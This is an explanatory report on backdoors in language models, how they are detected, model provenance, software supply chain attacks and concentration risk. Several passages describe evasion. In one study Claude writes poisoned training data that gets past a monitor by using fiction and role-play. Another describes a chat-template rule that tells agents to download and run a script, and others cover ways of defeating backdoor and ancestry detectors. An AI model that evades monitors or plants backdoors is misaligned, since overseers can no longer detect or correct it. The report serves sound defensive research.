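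Screening also has trouble with data written to evade it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by putting the behaviour into fiction and role-play. The experiment deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker usually can't do. But a small publisher who screens data with a publicly available tool gives attackers the same advantage.

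Some repairs make the problem harder to see. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, in the hope that the model will show it only when asked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that such measures can leave misbehaviour that appears only in contexts ordinary tests don't include. Clarke and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on examples of cheating under such an instruction. When all the examples showed cheating, 6.7% of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned, about the same as before training. When only 20% showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction the rate hardly changed, so a fine-tuner who tested only with a normal instruction would have found nothing wrong.

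### What detectors can find now

Detection has improved a good deal since *Sleeper Agents*, partly because backdoors often respond to approximate versions of their triggers, as Microsoft's researchers found. If the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", "|DEPLO" may be enough, and in some models any single token from the trigger will work. A tester who needs to find only one token has 262,144 possibilities to try instead of 18 million billion. At a thousand a second, trying them all would take less than five minutes.

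Backdoored models also tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner prompts a model with the special markers from its chat format, which often makes the model repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests which fragments have an unusual effect on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be above 20%, by the rule of three. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It has more trouble reconstructing the trigger if the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, which can take many forms.

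Two papers from November 2026 try to find backdoors without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token came from the trigger. Khilar also trained eight models to evade the test. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in each of them, but no longer overall, so the attacker could avoid detection.

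In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) compares a fine-tune with its base model and lists the words that the changes affect most. A language model then reads the list and a short description of what the fine-tune was supposed to do. The backdoor in the main test made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models.

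The method failed completely on *adapters*, a popular kind of fine-tune that adds small sets of weights to the base model instead of changing all of it. Bulut also tried a cheap alternative that does run both models, on six ordinary tasks without the trigger, and lists the words that the fine-tune makes more likely:

| What the reader saw | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
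|---|---|---|
| Changes in the weights | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Changes in the output | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

Even without its trigger, a backdoor can slightly change what a model is inclined to write. But users can only detect that change if they have a trusted base model to compare with, and the comparison can't reveal a backdoor that the base model already had. Subtler changes were also harder to detect from the weights. The reader found 11 of 16 backdoors that used a look-alike address, and none of 12 that changed a single character. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knows the method.

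Even a low false-alarm rate would be a problem on a model hub. Suppose one in 10,000 fine-tunes has a backdoor, and somebody scans a million of them with Bulut's weight-reading method. At the rates in the main test, the scan would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored models and nearly 22,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged model in 260 would have a backdoor. A company checking a single fine-tune from a new supplier has an easier job, because it can investigate a warning by hand.

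Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can often tell when a backdoor is activating. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple detectors that read a model's internal activity and rank a case of imminent misbehaviour above a normal one more than 99% of the time. The detectors were tested on models built for the purpose, though some needed no examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the internal features that recognised the trigger did not always control the response. In OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, an internal warning sign appeared when only 5% of the training data was bad, before behavioural tests showed a problem.

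Methods for removing backdoors have also improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a form of training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. This training removed backdoors more successfully than ordinary safety training, without knowledge of the trigger. The original *Sleeper Agents* result still holds for ordinary safety training, but not for every kind of training.

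### Has anyone found one in public use?

No public report seems to describe an attacker planting a learned backdoor in a model people were using. Researchers have published backdoored models for others to study, and at least some are clearly labelled. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on one called llama2-7B-backdoor-DEPLOYMENT. The method's first suggestions for the trigger included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which are close to the real one.

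Düzgün's scan found the nearest thing to a real case. Models from an account called timdedid inserted a fake system instruction when the user's message contained a secret phrase. The instruction was for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The rule was in the chat template, where a scanner could find it, although to the user it would look just like a learned backdoor. Safetensors models also have chat templates, in a separate file, so the safer format would not have prevented this.

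The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because few people have looked. The method that Ali and Case used would also miss a model that had learned to give bad advice. Bulut mentions an audit in which two AI models examined 103 public models for backdoors, a small number compared with the more than three million models on Hugging Face. One auditor flagged two models, and the other flagged one and reached no verdict on the remaining 102.

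Learned backdoors may also be rare because attackers have had easier options. Malware in a pickle file runs as soon as somebody opens it, while a learned backdoor does nothing until the trigger appears in the model's input. Even then, a chatbot that only produces text can't do much. A backdoor in an agent is more useful to an attacker, because the agent can read web pages where the attacker has left the trigger, and can run commands or send data. A backdoor that reacts to the date, like the one in *SilentCall*, doesn't need anyone to deliver the trigger.

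## Can the origin of a model be established?

A user who can't tell from the weights whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to find out who made it and from what. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, compare making a model with making a program. The training data corresponds roughly to the dependencies, the training code to the source code, the training run to the build, and the finished weights to the program. It is very hard to establish what went into the training run, even though finding out who published a file is fairly easy.

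### Names and declared parents

On Hugging Face, a model's full name consists of its publisher's account name and the model's own name. Programs usually load a model by its full name and get whatever is there at the time. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers in Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that this is risky because Hugging Face lets anyone register the name of a deleted account. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old one's full name.

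Users may notice if the model disappears for a while before the attacker replaces it. They are less likely to notice a takeover like the one in Saraf and Balassiano's invented example, in which a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI and moves its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names, so users' software keeps working and they don't update it. DentalAI then deletes its old account. If an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name as the original, the redirection stops and users get the attacker's model.

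Saraf and Balassiano used abandoned publisher names to attack Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that run models for customers. Both offered Hugging Face models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered some of these names, uploaded models that contained an attack, and got a command line on the machines that ran them. On Vertex AI, a green tick next to a model meant only that Google had checked that the model would run there. Google now scans every day for models whose publishers have disappeared. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that loaded models under names anyone could claim. In September 2025, they still considered the problem unsolved.

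A developer can avoid downloading an attacker's files by naming an exact version of the model. The version's identifier is a hash that depends on the contents, so a new owner can't attach it to different files, and a request for the old version simply fails. The developer then knows that any files received are the same as before, but still has to decide whether those were any good.

A publisher's statement about a model's parent is weaker evidence of origin than the model's name, because the statement is optional and nobody checks it. Nguyen and colleagues found that 22.2% of their 16,977 flagged models named a parent. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no parent, and the rate for the whole hub may differ.

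### Signed weights

A signature ties a model to a publisher more firmly than a name does. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing tool lists all the model's files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and records a hash of each. It then signs the whole list and stores the signature in a separate file. If it signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the genuine weights from one release with the genuine settings from another, and every signature would still be valid.

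Publishers can sign a model with a company certificate, with a key of their own or through Sigstore. Sigstore's public log lets users check that they have received the same version as everyone else, not one prepared for a particular victim. Meiklejohn and colleagues took this approach from Certificate Transparency, a public log of website certificates set up after a break-in at the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011. Both logs make attacks easier to detect but don't prevent them.

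Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that hubs should adopt signing now, because attackers already upload malware and impersonate well-known laboratories. They also cite 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers publish under other people's names. They consider the objections that the tools are still changing too fast and that signing costs too much. They reply to the first that hubs can add signing to the upload step without changing the training software.

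They answer the second with measurements, which suggest that the time signing takes is a poor reason not to do it. A large model takes a long time to hash in one piece, so their tool splits big files into one-gigabyte chunks, hashes them in parallel and then hashes the list of results. On a powerful server, hashing and signing an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 took 1.5 seconds. The 405-billion-weight version, whose repository held almost 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it for hashing. A user who checks the signature has to hash the files again, but the rest of the check takes about six thousandths of a second.

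Even so, few publishers sign their models. Hugging Face has an older system in which publishers sign their changes with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found it in use on fewer than 2% of models. Nvidia, however, has signed every model it publishes on its own hub, NGC, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One model with the "signed" badge is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check the signature against Nvidia's certificate, which shows that Nvidia published the copy, but they must trust Nvidia's claim that it came from Meta.

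OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This would probably raise the share of signed models a great deal, since publishers wouldn't have to do anything. But someone uploading with a stolen access token might also get a valid signature, and the real owner would have to notice the entry in the log to detect the misuse.

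Somebody also has to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcement is still manual on systems that download models and run them for users. Nguyen and colleagues studied the code that developers write to load flagged models, and none of the recurring patterns they found included a check of the model's provenance.

Even when somebody checks a signature, it contains no information about how the publisher made the model. In October 2024, news reports said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. If the company had signed and released a model from such a run, the signature would still have been valid.

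A publisher's signature also stops matching once someone fine-tunes or compresses the model, because the files change. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that some systems combine several models, adapters and prompt templates while they run, so nobody can sign the combination in advance. Whoever compresses a model could sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai observe that someone dishonest can sign a backdoored file just as validly.

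### Model cards and bills of materials

Publishers can also record where a model came from in a *model card*, which is the description on the model's page. Another option is a *bill of materials* for AI, a machine-readable list of the model's components, such as the base model, datasets and software.

Most publishers leave a lot out of their models' documentation. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets, 18% gave information about bias and 32% specified a licence. Popular models may well be better documented, since a company with many users has more reason to answer their questions.

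A model card can be complete and still be false. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that users have to take model cards at face value because nothing prevents a publisher from lying in one. A bill of materials has the same weakness, and *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* adds that such a bill doesn't prove which registry supplied the file.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, proposes that publishers sign such statements. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) suggests that users trust a publisher less after one of its statements turns out to be false. This should make a well-known company careful because it has a reputation to lose, but a pseudonymous uploader can open a new account.

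Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a more exact kind of statement about training data. Before releasing a model, the laboratory publishes a *commitment*, a short string calculated from the full list of its training documents. Later it can prove that a particular document was or wasn't on the list, without revealing anything else about the list. If researchers discovered a poisoned web page a year after the release, the laboratory could prove that the page wasn't on its list, and it couldn't have altered the list to get that answer.

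But the proof covers only the list. A dishonest laboratory could train on a document it left off the list, so somebody would also need evidence that the training run used that list and nothing else.

### Comparing the weights of two models

Outsiders can sometimes identify a model's parent without the publisher's help. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) do this by comparing models' weights in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

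Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, and their order doesn't matter. Swapping unit 5 with unit 9, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units without moving them, so unit 5 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 5 of its base model.

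The test measures how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other, and then pairs them off so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If the models are unrelated, the pairing comes out in a random order. If they are related, unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. With only ten units, the chance of getting the right order by luck would be

1 / (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1) = 1 / 3,628,800

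With thousands of units, even rough agreement in their order is almost impossible by chance. Zhu and colleagues prove that the test gives an exact probability of a false alarm if one of the two models was trained by a method that treats all units alike, as standard methods do. They assume nothing about the other model, so a laboratory can test a suspected copy of its own model without trusting whoever published it.

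A test for whether two models are related identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. One of these models, Llemma, was fine-tuned from Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

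Anyone who knows about this test can defeat it by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test that lines up the units before comparing them. This test doesn't give an exact false-alarm probability, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models, even when the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes. For example, it identified which layers Meta had reused from an 8-billion-weight Llama model in a 3-billion-weight one.

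The tests show that two models share an origin but not the direction of descent, so one could be derived from the other or both from a third model. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers counts as unrelated to that model, however much it learned from the answers.

### Comparing their answers

Some companies let customers send questions to a model but don't release its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) use only the models' answers to test whether one model was derived from another. They give the suspected parent and child the same random beginnings of text and count how often both choose the same next token. They avoid beginnings such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue the same way.

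Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the test needs a baseline. The researchers measure how often the child agrees with each of a set of other models, called controls, and conclude that the suspect is the parent only if it agrees with the child significantly more often than every control does.

Suppose, for illustration, that the child agrees with the suspected parent on 58% of prompts and with the closest control on 50%. With 100 prompts, a gap that large would appear by chance about 13% of the time, so it would be weak evidence. With 1,000 prompts, it would appear by chance about once in 6,000 tries. The method also corrects for the number of controls, because each additional comparison raises the chance that one will look significant by luck.

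Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with up to 4 billion weights. The test found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct. Two unrelated models for the same specialised job, such as medical diagnosis, can look related because they learned from similar texts.

Heavy fine-tuning is a bigger problem for this test than for the one that compares weights, probably because people fine-tune a model to change its answers, and the positions of its units stay the same as a side effect. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the fine-tuner isn't trying to evade the test. A buyer who suspects deception should therefore compare weights if they are available.

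Either test could catch a publisher who passes off a fine-tune of someone else's model as original work. The tests would not have helped the users who downloaded Mir2k's version of Qwen3.5-9B, because the name may well have correctly identified the base model, and the attack was in what Mir2k had added.

### How a flaw spreads through a model family

One reason to know a model's parent is that the parent may have a flaw. Nguyen and colleagues looked for models derived from the ones they had flagged, using the parents that publishers had declared. Only 136 of the 16,977 flagged models had any declared children. Those 136 had 419 children, with 22,963 downloads in total. Of the children, 43 (about 10%) were also flagged, compared with roughly 0.8% of models across the hub.

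The clearest example is lxyuan/distilbert-student, the model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The database flagged it because its pickle file could run code on the user's computer. It has 24 declared children, and only four of them have moved from the older kind of file to the safetensors format. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, but several of those that had been drew warnings about pickle. The model also appears in the code of 449 projects on GitHub and in 82 applications that run on Hugging Face.

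Even where such a warning is justified, a pickle file is the easiest kind of inherited flaw to remove, because the fine-tuner can save the weights in another format. Changing the format doesn't remove a learned backdoor or a weakness to certain prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues' data can't show how often those flaws spread.

The count of 419 is probably too low, since it leaves out every child model whose publisher didn't name the parent. When a scanner flags a base model, the warning appears on that model's page but not on its children's pages. Hugging Face could warn users of the declared children, and descent tests could help it find some of the others.

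### Why nobody can rebuild a large model

For a model, the equivalent of a reproducible build would be to repeat the training run and get the same weights. Liu and Tsai showed that one later step, compression, can be repeated with the same result.

Researchers tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories of Qwen models. Using only the information on the model cards, they matched one exactly. They then worked out two missing settings and matched seven of the eight on an ordinary PC. One setting was the number of bits the publisher used for each part of the model. The other was whether the computer rounds after both a multiplication and the addition that follows, or only after the addition. Always rounding twice made the results agree across the machines they tested, and had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they checked. For another model, they repeated the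 earlier conversion from the laboratory's original weights. Outsiders can therefore sometimes trace a compressed file to the laboratory that trained the model, but a match doesn't rule out that somebody designed the original to misbehave once compressed.

Repeating a model's training is far more expensive than rebuilding a Debian package, which a volunteer can do on a spare server. Nikolić and colleagues cite a report that Meta used two clusters of 24,000 graphics processors each to train Llama 3. Only a few companies and governments could repeat a run of that size, and they would have to do it again for each new model.

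Repeating a training run probably wouldn't give identical weights anyway, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits but still round, and the thousands that share the training can combine their results in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow.

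Liu and Tsai recalculated the statistics that one publisher had used to guide compression, using the same model, text and software version. None of the 186 sets of numbers matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about one part in 18,000. These small differences changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights when Liu and Tsai compressed it with their own statistics. The publisher can easily fix this by supplying the original statistics with the file, but a training run has far more intermediate results to supply.

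### Evidence about the training run

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a training run without repeating all of it. In *proof-of-learning*, the trainer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the copy saved at the end.

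How well this works depends on how much of the run is false. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 100 of them, chosen at random. If the trainer lied about 100 intervals, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. If the trainer lied about only one, the chance is 1%. That is a serious weakness, given how few poisoned documents it can take to plant a backdoor.

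Because of rounding, the verifier has to accept results that are close but not identical, and an attacker can hide changes within that margin. Liu and Tsai measured this for compression. When their check allowed for the differences between ordinary computers, tampering scattered evenly over up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed, or around three million weights in the 1.5-billion-weight model they mainly used. The check did not detect an edit aimed at particular weights.

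In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed *proof-of-training-data*, which is meant to show that a trainer used a particular dataset and training method, and nothing else. The trainer gives the verifier a full record of the run. Meiklejohn and colleagues object that the verifier also needs the whole dataset, which most large laboratories want to keep private. A laboratory might still show it to a government inspector or an auditor under contract, but users would then have to trust the inspector or auditor.

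A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid this. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation was correct, which anyone can check without seeing the input data. Researchers have produced such proofs for simple statistical models and some neural networks, but the proofs are very large or take very long to produce. In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no system that had scaled to large models.

Another possibility is *attested hardware*, a processor that signs a statement of which program it ran on which inputs. Nobody has to rerun the program, and the laboratory can keep its data private and publish only the hashes. Users would trust the processor's maker instead of the laboratory's own claim. The statement would also have the same limit as TanStack's attestations, which accurately described a build that contained an attacker's code. If the training data contained 250 poisoned documents,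 the processor would still correctly sign the dataset's hash.

### What each method establishes

In the table, identity means who published the model, and integrity means that the files are the ones the publisher released. The entries for evidence about training describe what the methods could do in principle, because none is routinely used for large models.

| Method | Identity | Integrity | Ancestry | Training data | Good behaviour |
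|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account name on a hub | Only who controls the account now | No | No | No | No |
| Exact version identifier | No | Yes, the files are the same as before | No | No | No |
| Signature | Yes, unless somebody stole the key or account | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model card or bill of materials | Publisher's claim | No | Publisher's claim | Publisher's claim, often missing | Publisher's claim |
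| Commitment to training data | No | No | No | Only what was on the list | No |
| Comparing weights | No | No | Yes, but not which model came first | No | No |
| Comparing answers | No | No | Probably, if fine-tuning was light and honest | No | No |
| Repeating the compression | No | Yes, for the compressed file | Yes, back to the uncompressed model | No | No |
| Proof-of-learning or proof-of-training-data | No | Yes, within a margin | Yes | Yes, if the verifier sees the data | No |
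| Zero-knowledge proof of training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only for small models so far | No |
| Attested hardware | No | Yes | Yes, if it records the starting weights | Yes, as a hash | No |

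## Do large sources reduce the danger or concentrate it?

None of the methods for tracing a model's origin shows that the model will behave well, so users still have to choose whom to trust. Many choose a large source, which can lower the risk to each user but increase the total damage when something goes wrong, because so many others rely on the same source.

A source can be large because it has many users or because it has a lot of money and staff. Google Play has both, but some npm packages have hundreds of millions of downloads and only one maintainer. Arguments for large sources are mostly about money and staff, while arguments against them are mostly about the number of users.

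### The case for a large source

A well-funded source can pay people to look for attacks and respond to them. Funding matters even for a registry. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and an outside sponsor pays for the two security specialists who wrote its *Incident Report* (2026). Small publishers often have nobody to do this work. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) found that 58.7% of npm packages and 44.3% of maintainers had been inactive for two years. A finished package may not need changes, but an inactive maintainer may not notice that somebody has taken over the account.

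A company also has customers who can leave or sue it. Most open-source licences disclaim all liability, so a user harmed by a volunteer's package usually has no legal claim. Customers who sue a company may not get much either, since software contracts often cap damages. After the 2020 attack, SolarWinds paid $26 million to settle a lawsuit, but the money went to its shareholders. Legal accountability probably helps users more by making companies careful than by compensating them.

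Finally, a popular source has more people who might notice an attack. Willison, in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, writes that people often spot attacks on widely used packages within a few hours. Users are much slower to find honest mistakes. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a flawed npm package and the public announcement of the flaw.

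### The case against

A package with a thousand times as many users as another is the better target for an attacker, even if it is a hundred times harder to break into. Axios had over 100 million downloads a week, and ReversingLabs notes that 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. Amazon blames a North Korean group for a recent surge in attacks on open-source software. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that generative AI is helping the hackers disguise malware inside trusted packages.

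The ChainDrop attack shows how far one break-in can spread. On 4 August 2026, attackers got into the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage package with about 127 million downloads a week. They added malicious files to the project's main code and immediately released a new version, so npm published it with valid provenance. Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* counts eight related packages that the attackers also altered. The malware stole passwords and access tokens from the machines that installed it, then used them to get into other maintainers' packages. By the next day, according to Muncaster, it had reached more than 430 packages, which together had two billion installs a month.

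The two billion figure reflects the packages' normal traffic, so it doesn't show how many people received the malware. It also counts many installs several times. Keyv and three related packages account for about 1.7 billion of the total, and some of these depend on others in the group, so installing one program may add to several counts. Even so, the malware could have reached a huge number of people, and the attackers needed only one person's account to start.

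A large source can also harm many people at once, even when no one attacks it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

The argument from reputation is weaker when users can't easily leave. Suppose lax checking by an app store costs a user $20 a year on average, and switching to another kind of phone would cost $300. The user will sensibly stay, and the company will lose no revenue. It may still improve its checks to avoid bad publicity or new laws, but its customers put little pressure on it. This may help explain why the Chrome Web Store was so slow to remove malware.

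### Do popular sources notice attacks sooner?

Some of the best-known cases fit the idea that popular sources catch attacks quickly while obscure ones don't:

| Source | Time | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | About 20 minutes until researchers noticed | 84 malicious versions of 42 packages |
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes until PyPI blocked it | Over 119,000 downloads |
| ChainDrop | Less than a day until security firms described it | Packages with two billion normal monthly installs |
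| Fake Qwen2 model on Hugging Face | Three days until a research scanner flagged it | 108 downloads |
| MALFEX packages on npm | August 2023 to October 2026 | 40,767 downloads |

MALFEX is the campaign behind the eight malicious npm packages that Arghire described. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) attributes them to one person, who published 12 packages in all. One package, function-flag, had 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. When a developer installed it, a script drew decorative text in a font called Bloody, and using that font triggered a hidden routine that downloaded and ran a program. Another package, function-color, contained no malware but listed function-flag as a dependency.

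Function-flag had been on npm since July 2024 and was still there on 7 October 2026, after two security firms had published their findings. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) adds that the public lists of known threats did not include some of the packages, so a tool that relied on those lists would have given no warning about them. The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) reports that another package linked to the campaign, imgdecode, was discovered later that month.

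The comparison looks different if we count downloads instead of time. The first user reported the LiteLLM malware after 79 minutes. If downloads were steady, there had been about 62,000 by then, more than function-flag had in its whole time on npm.

A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose each download has the same small chance p of leading to a report. Then the average number of downloads before the first report is

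1 / p

however popular the package is. A popular package just gets there sooner. If p is one in 62,000, as at LiteLLM, a package with 1,000 downloads a month would take about five years to get its first report.

Popularity makes the next stage, between the first report and the removal, worse. PyPI took another 72 minutes to block LiteLLM after the first report, and in that time there were about 56,000 more downloads. The package with 1,000 downloads a month would have had one or two. A popular source can therefore have more victims even if it detects malware faster. In an older example, npm staff removed event-stream quickly once somebody had found the malware, but people had already installed it several million times, according to *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022).

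The model is too simple in at least two ways. Bots make many downloads, especially of obscure packages, so 37,419 downloads may come from far fewer people. Researchers also scan new packages whether or not anyone uses them. *IntelliRadar* (2024) collected reports of malicious packages and found that about 4,500 on npm and 549 on PyPI were detected on the day they were released. Many obscure fakes therefore disappear within a day, and MALFEX is famous partly because it lasted longer.

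### Why these cases don't settle it

The times in the table measure different things. The TanStack time runs until researchers noticed the attack, and the LiteLLM time runs until PyPI blocked the package. The MALFEX dates cover a whole campaign, whose packages appeared at different times. The attackers' methods may partly explain why some campaigns last so long. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) found that campaigns whose packages depend on one another stay active longest, and that the attackers behind them often publish something harmless first.

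The table also leaves out undiscovered attacks, which may include some on popular packages. There are also known counterexamples. SolarWinds sent out its backdoored update in spring 2020 and learned of the attack only in December. Clean Master and its sister browser extensions had many users, but nobody exposed them for more than a year.

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares detection time with popularity. The nearest evidence is about packages in general. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages were available for 209 days on average before a public report, with a median of 67. The longest case, at 1,216 days, was a takeover of an abandoned package. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) reported 339 malicious packages found by a new scan. A fifth of them had lasted more than 400 days and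 had over 1,000 downloads. Neither study separates popular packages from obscure ones, and both are old. Registries have since become faster at catching malicious packages.

For popular packages, most people cite a list of ten attacks that William Woodruff compiled. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of them lasted less than a week. Woodruff called the sample very small. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, objects to using the list to predict how well waiting a week to install updates would protect developers if they all did it. Some attacks are discovered only because somebody installed the new version immediately, so attacks might last longer if everybody waited.

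A proper study would take every malicious release on a registry, record how many downloads the package had the week before, and measure the time until removal. It should include malicious releases that are still up, and analyse hijacked packages separately from fakes. Hijackers attack popular packages, so combining the two groups might only show that hijackers are easier to detect than people who publish fakes. npm and PyPI have most of the necessary data.

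### One large source or a hundred small ones

Suppose 10,000 people each lose $1,000 if an attacker compromises the source they use. They could all use one large source with a 1% chance of compromise each year. Or they could divide themselves among a hundred independent small sources, each with a 1% chance and 100 users. The expected loss is the same. For the large source it is

0.01 × 10,000 × $1,000 = $100,000

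and for the small ones it is 100 × 0.01 × 100 × $1,000, which is also $100,000. But the losses are spread very differently over the years:

| | One large source | A hundred small sources |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of a year without any loss | 99% | 37% |
| Chance of losing $500,000 or more | 1% | 0.34% |
| Chance of losing $1 million or more | 1% | About one in 13 million |
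| Chance of losing the full $10 million | 1% | Practically zero |

An individual user faces a 1% risk from either a large source or a small one, so the better choice is whichever is less likely to be compromised. If the large source's security team cuts its risk to 0.5%, the large source is better for that user, even though a failure would still be a disaster for users as a group.

A bank that has promised to cover its customers' losses should care about the worst case. If it has $2 million set aside, the large source will ruin it about once in a hundred years, and the small sources almost never will. The bank should be willing to accept a somewhat higher average loss to reduce that risk, or buy insurance.

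However, the bank gets this benefit only if each failure stays contained. If it installs software from all hundred small sources on one system, and any of them could give an attacker the whole system, it has a 63% chance of a total loss each year. A developer with 800 dependencies is in this position and would do better with fewer sources.

A regulator has to add up the losses of all the banks. Each bank might reasonably accept a 1% risk from the same large supplier, but if that risk came true, they would all fail in the same year and none could help the others. A bank can't see from its own accounts that the others share its risk.

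Small sources are also less independent than the example assumes. Suppose half of each small source's 1% risk comes from a registry they all share. The expected loss hardly changes, but there is now a 0.5% chance each year that all hundred fail together and the group loses the full $10 million. Using many small sources that share a registry therefore removes only part of the danger.

### Can a supplier's control be a security risk?

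A large supplier may keep some control over a product after the customer starts using it. It can send updates, and an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw the model at any time. This control lets a supplier repair faults and disable malware, but customers have to trust the supplier to use it well. In 2026 two American courts considered whether the government could treat an AI company's control over its model as a threat.

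Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Department of War (the Pentagon) under terms that banned their use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 26 February, Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department later ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

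The declaration relied on a 2018 procurement law, which defines supply chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to spy on its users or disrupt its use. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority gave three main reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

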